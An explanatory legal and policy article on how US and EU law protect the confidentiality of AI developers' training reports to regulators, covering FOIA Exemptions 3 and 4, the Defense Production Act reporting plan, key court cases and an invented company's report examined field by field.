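# Confidentiality protections for AI training disclosures to government regulators

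## What AI developers report to governments and how it can become public

A training disclosure is information that an AI developer gives a government about how it trained a model or plans to train one. It can cover computing power, hardware, data, test results and the security around the finished model. Developers closely guard most of this information, and governments that ask for it usually promise to keep it confidential. These promises depend on a mix of laws on industrial surveys, public records and official secrecy, many of which are decades older than the AI industry.

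Two official lists give a good idea of what governments want to know. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs industry surveys and export controls, set out its questions in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). In the European Union, the AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that their developers must keep ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

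### What the reports contain

Under the BIS proposal, a company would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and of any computing cluster above a set speed. BIS would then have asked about the training, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), how the company protected the training and the weights, and red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The executive order also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster. BIS described the material as "extremely sensitive".

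The European list, in Annex XI of the EU AI Act, covers methods in more detail. It includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data and how the developer selected it, the training compute, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, also report their evaluation results and describe their adversarial testing. The list does not cover the hardware's location or the security of the model's weights.

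Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If two models perform alike and one took a third of the arithmetic, a rival who learns both figures knows that one laboratory has found a better method, and roughly how much better. Laboratories usually keep the number secret for that reason, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It quoted Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who conceded that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. McCandlish nevertheless revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which would have put those training runs below the BIS reporting threshold.

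Independent estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers have no estimate at all for half of the models they track, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Competitors could therefore learn a good deal from an official figure, though regulators would learn less from it than they once would have. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute, and using more compute in that stage reliably produced a stronger model. Later training stages and machine-generated training data have since weakened that link.

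A competitor that knows the size of a cluster can estimate how soon its owner can train the next model. The cluster's location is more useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could watch, infiltrate or sabotage the site. A developer's plans for the coming six months amount to a rough release schedule.

Rivals and copyright holders' lawyers would both like to know which archives a developer thought worth paying for and what it filtered out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that withholding information about training data can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Training methods are more central to a developer's business. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report their architecture, data filtering, human feedback and reward functions (the scoring rules that steer a model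 during training) only to governments, but share safety test results with other developers and independent experts as well.

The line between those two groups is blurry, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A technique that makes a model safer often makes it better too, and a red-team report on how testers broke the safeguards shows others how to do it. BIS wanted the results of tests on whether models could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, manipulate events or replicate themselves. A hostile intelligence service would use those results to decide which models to steal. A description of how the weights are secured would then help it steal them, and it would have the finished product without paying for the training.

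### A fictional report

Larkfield AI is an invented company, and every figure in the report below is invented. Later sections apply each body of law to it.

| Item | What Larkfield reports |
|---|---|
| Training run | 3×10^26 operations over 43 days, beginning on 2 March |
| Cluster | 100,000 chips at one named site, with a top speed of 2×10^20 operations per second |
| Data sources | A web crawl, public computer code, two licensed news archives, scanned books bought through a broker, and text written by an older model, with the share of each and the filtering rules |
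| Weight security | Encrypted copies at two sites; 60 employees with access; two approvals for any transfer; no limit yet on outgoing traffic at the backup site |
| Red-team results | Before safeguards, the model found exploitable flaws in 9 of 40 test programs; after safeguards, in 1 of 40, with a description of the attack that still worked |

Some entries can be estimated from others, so hiding one number may require hiding several. Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run. If Larkfield's cluster averages 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it performs 8×10^19 operations per second and takes 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days, to complete 3×10^26 operations. Suppose an official blacks out the compute figure but leaves the cluster's maximum speed and the length of the run. A competitor who guesses that the chips averaged between 30 and 50 per cent of that speed can put the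 total between 2.25×10^26 and 3.75×10^26, which is far more accurate than an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact test varies between laws. Confidential commercial information is a broader category that covers business information a company keeps private, even if it doesn't meet the trade secret test.

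Larkfield's filtering rules are a good candidate for a trade secret. They are steps in making the product, they took effort to develop, and a rival could copy them. The number of chips fits better under confidential commercial information, because Larkfield keeps it private and competitors would like to have it, but it is not a method of making anything.

How much the distinction matters depends on which law applies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, courts have settled on a narrow definition of a trade secret for public-records purposes, as a plan, formula, process or device with a direct link to production. They have accepted drug formulas and technical blueprints. They have refused general descriptions of how a finished product performs, which makes it harder to argue that red-team scores are trade secrets. They have also refused ingredient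 categories too vague to reveal a formula. By analogy, "licensed news archives" might not qualify where the exact proportions and filtering rules would. An older, wider definition covers almost any compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over rivals who lack it, so even the chip count might qualify under it.

Calling information a trade secret does not make it one. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that information that is already known or easy to find out cannot qualify, yet firms often assert trade secrecy over material that may not. A company also loses trade secret protection for whatever it publishes voluntarily. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, a record of how well successive models predict text before later training, and remarked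 that laboratories rarely share such data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, explained that this is because the curve reflects a company's strength in data, architecture and algorithms. Anthropic can no longer claim the published curve as a secret, though it can still claim the methods behind it.

### Four ways out

A confidential report can reach outsiders in four ways, and no single law covers them all: the agency can choose to release it, a requester or a court can force its release, officials can pass it to other officials or to legislators, or someone can steal or leak it.

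Non-disclosure statutes govern voluntary release by the agency and bind the officials who hold the report. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), on which BIS relied, bars publication of survey information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality. An agency could reveal information from Larkfield's report without posting it online, for example by publishing a total or average across companies. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and in a group that small, such a figure may be enough to identify one of them.

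Public-records law can force an agency to release what developers report. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor or a foreign citizen, request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who is refused can sue, and a judge then decides whether the exemption applies. The two exemptions that matter most for training disclosures are Exemption 3, which covers records that another federal statute protects, and Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. An exemption generally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, so FOIA alone does not stop an agency from publishing exempt records.

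The EU's counterpart is Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and so applies to the AI Office. *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) describes a system in which every document is in principle open to the public unless it falls under a protected interest. Article 4(2) (reproduced on BAILII) requires the institutions to refuse access where disclosure would undermine commercial interests, including intellectual property, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is "an overriding public interest ...". The text of Exemption 4 contains no such override, so a journalist seeking Larkfield's red-team results could make a public-interest argument under the EU regulation that the US exemption does not provide for. Wyatt's title suggests that this argument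 seldom succeeds.

A third kind of rule governs sharing inside government by specifying which officials may receive a report, what they may use it for and what duties come with it. BIS might pass Larkfield's security description to a defense agency, or a congressional committee might ask for it. Neither transfer would make the description public, and an agency cannot use FOIA's exemptions to refuse a request from Congress. But each transfer creates another copy and another group of people who could disclose it.

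Protecting disclosures from theft and leaks requires both criminal penalties and good security. Penalties may deter an official from leaking, but they cannot make a published cluster location secret again, and they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that the courts cannot reach. Kolt and colleagues therefore put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs. In its proposal, BIS was still asking the public how it should collect and store the data, and it planned to receive the quarterly notifications by email.

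### What each side stands to lose

Developers argue that companies disclose less when confidentiality protections are weak. This argument has some support in American law. The Department of Justice's guide quotes the Supreme Court's view that assurances about proprietary information encourage companies to cooperate with federal programs. Some developers explicitly make disclosure conditional on confidentiality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to share model information and test results with governments "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures", and marks the company down for vague wording. A legal duty to report reduces developers' power to bargain for confidentiality but doesn't remove it, because a company can still answer compulsory questions narrowly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also warns that AI firms may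 manipulate what they share, much as banks game stress tests.

Regulators in other fields also routinely get confidential access. The same work points out that drug inspectors enter factories, tax authorities read company accounts and antitrust officials subpoena commercial records. Those regulators, however, have a settled view of what firms must do, which governments lack for AI. The lawyer Gauci stresses in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that giving a document to a regulator bound to secrecy is different from publishing it. Larkfield's fear of copying is a strong reason not to publish information but a much weaker reason not to give it to the regulator.

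The public complains that it cannot judge oversight it cannot see. If BIS read Larkfield's report and did nothing about the unprotected backup site, nobody outside BIS and Larkfield would know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while publicly casting doubt on it, and that researchers at ExxonMobil modeled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain. Confidential reporting would have given regulators that research without warning smokers, who would have had to trust the regulators to act.

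How much the public needs to know varies by item. Ritchie asks companies to publish only their training compute, because it would help show whether AI progress comes mainly from more hardware, which takes years to build, or from better methods, which can spread much faster. Ritchie argues that companies already calculate this figure to report to regulators and could publish it the same day. The public doesn't need the street address of Larkfield's cluster to follow the debate about AI progress. The red-team results are harder to decide on, because the public could learn something about the risk from the score of 1 in 40, but an attacker could learn how to use the surviving attack from its description.

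## How US freedom-of-information law treats business secrets

If a journalist asked BIS for Larkfield's report under FOIA, the bureau's lawyers would probably first invoke Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, many federal courts treated business information as "confidential" only if its release was likely to cause substantial harm, usually to the submitter's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a dispute about grocery stores and food stamps.

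### Food stamps and grocery sales

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every store that took food stamps, and the amount each store redeemed each year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses but withheld the amounts, so the newspaper sued.

The trial judge applied a version of a 1974 test from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Under that test, information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or cause "substantial harm" to the submitter's competitive position. The judge heard two days of evidence about harm. Witnesses for the department explained that grocery chains build models of consumer behavior to choose new sites and plan their sales. These models rely on estimates of rivals'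 sales, which are slow and expensive to produce, and a rival's true figures would make the models much more accurate. The newspaper called no fact witnesses and didn't deny that the stores kept the figures private, arguing only that the harm would not be substantial. The judge agreed and ordered the department to release the figures.

The department chose not to appeal but alerted the stores, and their trade association, the Food Marketing Institute (FMI), appealed instead. FMI won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that FOIA does not define "confidential". Dictionaries from the 1960s, when Congress passed the act, defined the word as private or secret, and Gorsuch found none that mentioned competitive harm. The 1974 test rested heavily on testimony at hearings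 about a different bill, which Congress never passed. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit had stopped applying the test to information that companies submitted voluntarily, and asked only whether the company would customarily keep such information from the public. The Supreme Court saw no good reason to give the same word two different meanings.

On the new reading, information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Supreme Court held that the owner must keep the information private. It did not decide whether the government must also promise privacy, because officials had long made that promise to the stores.

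That promise also helped FMI answer the newspaper's argument that it had nothing to gain from winning, since Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold records and the department could still choose to publish. The Court replied that the government had stated unequivocally that it would not release the figures unless a court made it do so. If an agency wanted to publish, the company that submitted the records could not rely on that answer and would need to file a reverse-FOIA suit to stop the release.

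### What counts as commercial

To withhold information under Exemption 4, an agency must show either that the information is a trade secret or that it is commercial or financial, came from a "person" outside the federal government, and is privileged or confidential. In both cases, the agency must also address a separate requirement, added in 2016, that release would foreseeably do harm.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Argus Leader* made confidentiality much easier to prove, so more of the argument is now about what counts as "commercial". The law professor Varadarajan, in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, welcomes this shift as a way to limit the damage Varadarajan believes the decision did. The leading case is *CREW v. DOJ* (2023), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In 2019 the Justice Department announced that it would resume federal executions with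 a new drug, pentobarbital. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked for the Bureau of Prisons' records of buying the drug. The bureau withheld its contractors' names, and prices, quantities, dates and other terms that might reveal them. It argued that opponents of the death penalty would harass any company they could identify and that the company would lose business.

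The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough. Information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must concern the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. A fact does not become commercial information just because a company may lose money when the public learns it. The judges pointed out that when Congress wanted an exemption to depend on the consequences of release, as it did for personal privacy and law enforcement, it wrote those consequences into the text. They also reasoned that, because contractors often lose business when they are publicly criticized, the bureau's argument would let an agency and a contractor hide almost any embarrassing fact by agreeing to keep it secret.

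The court left open whether a supplier's name can be commercial, and sent the case back so that the bureau could try to prove that it is. Senior Judge Sentelle, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, would have asked whether the identity of a party to a contract can be commercial information. The answer may well be yes, since a contract to supply drugs is plainly about the exchange of goods.

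In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit extended the same approach to numbers, which matters more for AI. Federal contractors had to tell the Labor Department how many people they employed in each of ten job categories, broken down by sex, race and ethnicity. A nonprofit news organization requested several years of these reports. The department withheld 16,755 of them after 4,141 contractors objected, and the court tested the department's argument on five of those companies.

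One was Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards. It sells guard hours, and the department argued that the number of guards it employs shows how many hours it can supply. The Ninth Circuit found the link too weak, because the volume of hours also depends on schedules and work locations, and profit depends on wages and overheads, none of which appeared in the reports. The judges held that information is commercial if a company makes it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Sales figures, prices, customer lists, supply chains and contract terms all qualify.

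The trial judge in that case had also ordered the reports released, but on the ground that they had no commercial value. The Ninth Circuit upheld the release but rejected this reasoning, because Exemption 4 does not require information to have commercial value. A court could therefore accept that competitors would want a figure and still rule that the figure is not commercial.

Companies have a much stronger claim to secrecy when the record describes how they make a product. In *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an environmental group wanted documents that the meat company Tyson Foods had submitted to get a "climate friendly" label for a brand of beef. The agency withheld a method for calculating the greenhouse gases from each stage of production and a table of the points at which suppliers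 could reduce emissions. The group argued that these documents were only about measuring the beef's climate impact and had little to do with making it.

Judge Mehta disagreed, finding that the calculations were trade secrets because they were part of the production process. Tyson used the method to produce beef with at least 10 per cent lower emissions, and could not sell the beef under the label without it. For completeness, Mehta also found that the calculations were confidential commercial information. Some of the underlying science was public, but Tyson had adapted it to its own production and kept the adapted version secret. The judge relied largely on sworn statements from Tyson executives, which the group had little means to contradict. The group had received the full documents in a separate lawsuit against Tyson, but no longer had them because of a protective order.

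This ruling is compatible with the CREW decision, which Mehta applied as binding law. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned material close to a recipe. It offers little help to a company that wants to hide a headcount or a supplier's name.

### Information from outside the government

Courts read "person" broadly enough to include companies, nonprofits, state governments and foreign agencies, but not the federal government. According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, an agency's summary of what a company told it still qualifies, and so can an official's comments if outsiders could use them to work out the company's information.

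Larkfield ran its own red-team tests, so its results came from a person, as Exemption 4 requires. If government experts had tested the model, it would be less certain that the results met this requirement. The guide cites a 1969 case in which federal employees tested commercial hearing aids with government equipment. The court held that the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, and that the test data belonged to the government. In 2004, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit protected inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins. A court could treat a score from a government test of an AI model either way. The government might have another ground for withholding the score, but the developer could not count on Exemption 4.

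### Confidentiality and the question of a promise

Courts have applied the word "privileged" in Exemption 4 mainly to communications with lawyers, so it covers little that matters for training disclosures. Most companies will depend on "confidential", and they need evidence of how they actually treat the information. The Department of Justice lists the facts that courts look for: limits on access inside the company, restrictive markings on documents, confidentiality agreements, and whether the information is already public. An official's general impression that an industry keeps such things private is not enough. Agencies have lost cases because they relied on unsworn letters from companies, which courts treated as hearsay. BIS would therefore need a sworn statement from someone at Larkfield who knows how the company handles the material.

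Courts have not agreed on whether the government must also have promised secrecy. Trial judges in Washington treat a missing promise as one factor among several. In the Tyson case, Judge Mehta held that a company that submits information voluntarily doesn't need a promise at all. Other courts have assumed without deciding that Exemption 4 requires a promise, then found that the agency had made one, at least by implication. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019) advised agencies to consider whether the circumstances of a company's submission implied a promise.

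A company usually loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency warned that it might publish the information. Several courts have held that information stops being confidential once the agency has announced that it will release it. One California judge treated a loan form's reference to FOIA and the Privacy Act as a warning that some information might be released. The wording of a reporting form could therefore decide a case, so an agency that wants to protect training disclosures should say on the form that it will keep them secret. A developer that sees no such promise has good reason to ask for one before it files.

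### Foreseeable harm

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The *Argus Leader* made its request before the act took effect, and the Supreme Court did not mention the act, so lower courts had to decide which interest Exemption 4 protects.

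Varadarajan describes two trial-court decisions from 2019 that disagreed about which interest the law protects. In a case about military contractors, a California judge held that the protected interest is secrecy itself. Publication always destroys secrecy, so on this view the agency always wins and the 2016 act adds nothing. In a case about border wall contracts, a judge in Washington asked instead whether release would cause genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests. That judge acknowledged that the 2016 act partly replaces the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court had just overruled.

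The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) also required commercial or financial harm in *Seife v. FDA*. Charles Seife, a journalist, wanted clinical-study records behind the approval of a muscular dystrophy drug. Several reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration had opposed the approval, but their superiors had overruled them. The court reasoned that Congress passed the 2016 act for cases where an exemption applies but release would do no harm, and that such cases could never arise if losing secrecy itself counted as harm. Seife still lost because the drug company had explained in reasonable detail how release would hurt it. The judges also noted that FOIA has no exception for records that would serve public health.

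The newer requirement is easier to meet than the 1974 test because the harm need not be substantial. The grocery stores would probably have met it, since the Supreme Court, in deciding whether FMI could appeal, found that disclosure would likely cause its members some financial injury. Tyson also met it. Its executives swore that rivals could use the documents to reverse-engineer its program without paying for the research. Tyson had by then agreed in a settlement not to advertise its beef as climate-friendly for five years unless experts substantiated the claims, but Judge Mehta held that rivals could still profit from its work. He did not rule on whether damage to Tyson's reputation would also have counted.

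The harm requirement is more likely to force the disclosure of old or trivial records than valuable ones. It may also have less effect in the western states, because the Ninth Circuit did not rule on it in the Labor Department case. The court also left open whether the 2016 act's exception for disclosures prohibited by law covers those barred by the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to reveal certain business information without legal authority. If it does, an agency might be able to withhold much of what companies submit without showing any harm.

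### For and against the *Argus Leader* test

Varadarajan objects that the Supreme Court's test depends too much on how the companies that want secrecy usually treat their records. A company can make nearly any commercial record confidential by never publishing it, even when the record would show whether a regulator is doing its job. Varadarajan's examples include the documents Boeing gave the aviation regulator to return its 737 Max to service after two crashes. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, feared that the public would lose information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". Breyer agreed with the majority that agencies should not have to prove substantial competitive harm, but wanted them to show some genuine economic harm. A bill to restore the old test failed in Congress.

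The best argument for the decision is that Congress, rather than the courts, should write the law. Congress exempted "confidential" information, and the ordinary meaning of that word doesn't require that disclosure cause harm. If the result is too secretive, Congress can change it, as it had already begun to do in 2016. The newspaper urged the Court to read exemptions narrowly because FOIA exists to promote disclosure, but Gorsuch replied that the exemptions are also part of the act's purpose and deserve a fair reading. The test is also easier to apply, because a company filing a report knows whether it keeps a figure private but can't know whether a judge would find the harm from its release "substantial."

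FMI made a more practical argument in *Supreme Court Remands and Reverses Decision Against Food Marketing Institute*, welcoming the ruling because it would prevent disclosures that put businesses at a competitive disadvantage. This does little to justify replacing the old test, which already protected companies from serious competitive harm. The ruling matters most for information whose release would cause a company slight harm or none. Where courts follow the Second Circuit, agencies must once again release information if doing so would cause no harm.

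### Larkfield's report, field by field

Suppose that BIS holds the report, that no other statute protects it, and that Larkfield has published none of it. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so BIS would have to justify withholding each field separately.

The filtering rules are the entry most likely to be protected. Like Tyson's calculations, they could count as trade secrets even if Larkfield had started from published research. The exact share of each data source is nearly as likely to be protected. The names of the two news archives are probably commercial, since the Ninth Circuit counts supply chains among the intimate details of a business, but an archive may have announced the deal itself. Larkfield may want to hide the scanned books because authors might sue. Under the CREW decision, fear of bad publicity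 would not make the purchase commercial, but buying raw material for a product is commercial anyway, so BIS should meet that requirement. It would then have to persuade a judge that a rival could use the information, or that the cost of a copyright suit is the kind of harm the 2016 act covers. The second argument is largely untested.

The training compute figure should qualify, though the case for it is weaker. A requester would compare it with Allied Universal's guards, arguing that it measures something that went into the product, not what Larkfield sold or earned. BIS could answer that the D.C. Circuit has treated operating details of nuclear power plants as commercial, and that a training run is Larkfield's central production process. The harm from disclosure is easy to explain, because the figure would show rivals how efficient Larkfield's methods are. Withholding the start date is harder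 to defend, because the date hints at Larkfield's schedule before the model's release but may be of no use to anyone a year later.

It is doubtful that BIS could withhold the number of chips, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Like a payroll of guards, the number shows only the most Larkfield could produce, and actual output depends on how much of the time the chips are busy and how well the software uses them. BIS would have a better argument that the hardware figures reveal the training compute. The CREW decision allows this kind of argument but requires the agency to prove it. In that case, the Bureau of Prisons had withheld drug quantities and expiry dates because they might identify its suppliers, and the court demanded a specific explanation of how they would do so. BIS could give one for Larkfield, since the cluster's top speed and the length of the run together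 come close to revealing the compute figure. This would justify blacking out the speed or the length of the run, but perhaps not both.

The cluster's location is the entry with the weakest claim to protection. A building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, and its address may appear in planning records or on a company website. The Department of Justice cites a case in which a court refused to protect a farm's street address because the business had listed it online. Even if Larkfield has kept the address private, the main danger of disclosure is sabotage or spying, and a security risk does not make an address commercial. One Washington judge protected the names and locations of oil refineries that had applied for an exemption from fuel rules, but did so two years before the CREW decision. If the government wanted to keep the location secret for national security reasons,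 it would do better to classify the information and use Exemption 1, which covers properly classified records.

The description of weight security raises a similar difficulty, though Larkfield has a stronger argument here because thieves could use the description to steal its main product, which is a serious financial harm. BIS would still have to show that the description is itself commercial. In 2021 a New York judge held that information about how Volkswagen designed and repaired its compliance program was not commercial, because the government had failed to connect it to sales, profits or similar business facts. That same year, a Washington judge found that reports on a bank's compliance, which described the technology it used to detect financial crime, were commercial. Larkfield's controls protect the product it sells, so they look more like the bank's technology, but the outcome isn't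 certain.

The red-team results are unlikely to be trade secrets, but they are commercial information, because the D.C. Circuit has long treated reports on a product's good and bad qualities as commercial. BIS would have a strong claim to withhold the description of the attack that still works, since Larkfield could lose customers and money if criminals used it. The claim to withhold the score of 1 in 40 on its own is more doubtful. A court might order its release if the only foreseeable result is that the public thinks less of Larkfield.

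Larkfield's claim to confidentiality fails if its chief executive tells an interviewer that the run took 3×10^26 operations, because the company is then no longer treating the figure as private. If the executive says only that the run took "more than 10^26", the exact total is still private. Similarly, McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's 2026 models gave a ceiling for most of them but no totals. An estimate by outside researchers should not defeat the claim either, because Larkfield did not publish it. But a habit of publishing compute figures could, because a company that released them for its last three models would struggle to swear that it customarily keeps them secret.

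The government can also lose the exemption through carelessness, because the public-domain doctrine bars an agency from withholding information that it has already placed in a permanent public record. The requester must point to the same specific information in that record, not merely something similar. During the CREW appeal, the Bureau of Prisons discovered that seven records it had withheld in full were already in the public file of another lawsuit with limited redactions.

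### Exemption 3 and the 2009 citation rule

Exemption 4 gives the least protection to some of the entries the government has most reason to hide, such as the cluster's location. Congress can solve that problem by passing a secrecy statute, which would take effect under FOIA through Exemption 3. That exemption applies to whatever the statute covers, even if the information isn't commercial or the company doesn't keep it private. The D.C. Circuit told the Bureau of Prisons that Congress could pass such a statute, noting that several states had passed laws to conceal their suppliers of execution drugs.

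To qualify under Exemption 3, a statute must deal explicitly with disclosure to the public, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. An agency cannot read a secrecy rule into a statute that is silent on the subject. The statute must also either require the agency to withhold the material or limit its discretion to release it. A statute that leaves some discretion must set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of material to withhold. A law that merely let officials keep records secret whenever they thought it wise would not qualify.

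Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it. This makes it harder to pass a secrecy clause unnoticed in a long bill, and courts enforce the rule strictly. In *Long v. ICE* (2015), the government tried to withhold records under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The judge ruled that the act could not support Exemption 3 because Congress had passed it after the deadline without the citation. If Congress required AI developers to report their training runs and promised them secrecy but omitted the citation, the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 and argue for withholding each field.

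An executive order that promises confidentiality does not normally satisfy Exemption 3, which requires a statute. Two appeals courts have recognized a narrow exception for export-license applications. The Export Administration Act, which kept these applications secret, repeatedly lapsed, and presidents used other powers granted by Congress to keep its rules in force by executive order. The courts held that the applications stayed exempt during the gaps because the orders continued a secrecy rule that Congress had written.

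Once a statute qualifies, the judge usually asks only whether the records fall within it. Some courts read the statute's terms narrowly to favor disclosure, while others defer to the agency. The agency may also avoid having to show foreseeable harm, because the 2016 act does not require this where another law prohibits disclosure. A qualifying statute that covered Larkfield's whole report would protect the cluster's address and the filtering rules equally. The DPA dates from 1950, so the citation rule does not apply to its original text, but BIS would still have to show that the act qualifies despite the discretion it gives the President.

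## The Defense Production Act and the 2023–2024 US reporting plan

In 2023 the Biden administration used the DPA to require AI developers to report on their training runs. Section 705 of the act lets the President demand information from companies, and subsection 705(d) restricts what officials may do with it. BIS promised developers the full protection of that subsection, which prevents officials from choosing to publish a company's report more reliably than it prevents release under FOIA.

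Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it to expand missile production and speed up baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Its best-known power lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS runs such surveys for the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies, usually asking about employment, suppliers, finances and research.

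### The order and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Section 4.2 also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

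Because the order relied on the DPA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to connect AI training with national defense. In its notice of the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and signals equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were coming, whether they were reliable and whether an attacker could disable them. BIS said the government also needed to know what hostile states or terrorists could do with them.

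The act's definition of national defense supports this argument because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. But the models were commercial and had mostly civilian customers. A company that objected to the questions could have argued that BIS was regulating an industry while claiming to study it.

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a rule, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Under section 705, anyone who willfully failed to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In September the bureau confirmed that it had collected information on the order's topics, but it did not name any company, say how many had responded or summarize their answers. It offered only an estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting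 thresholds, and a remark that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

### The proposed rule

The September notice proposed to turn the survey into a standing reporting requirement in a new section of the BIS regulations, 15 CFR 702.7. A company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report acquiring or developing any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

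The thresholds for clusters and models were roughly consistent, since a cluster just over the speed threshold, running at 40 per cent of its maximum, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Chips spend most of a training run multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and BIS counted each multiplication and addition as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have arrived at about half the official total. BIS also defined training to include later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a developer could not leave those out of its description. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which BIS planned to handle in a separate survey.

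Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering plans for the following six months. Suppose Larkfield had decided by autumn to do the training run it began on 2 March. It would have had to notify BIS by 15 October, four and a half months before training started. BIS would then have sent its detailed questions, and Larkfield would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven to clarify an unclear one. By December, BIS could have held a full account of the model before it had been trained. Competitors would probably value that account more than the same one a year after release.

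The questions had to cover training, the model's weights and red-team results, including what the company had done in response to the tests. BIS could also ask for any other information about safety, reliability or national security. The proposal did not list data sources or filtering rules, but BIS could have asked about them under the general heading of training activities. The bureau expected the reporting to take about 5,000 hours a year across the industry, or roughly 330 hours each if shared among 15 companies.

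A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

The compute threshold soon became outdated, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it. The company might still have had to report under the cluster threshold, and BIS could then have asked about any dual-use model. But the proposed text applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, not to already having one. A laboratory that had its hardware and trained strong models with less than 10^26 operations each could eventually have stopped reporting. BIS had planned to update the thresholds, as the order required, but a lower compute threshold would also have covered companies with much weaker models.

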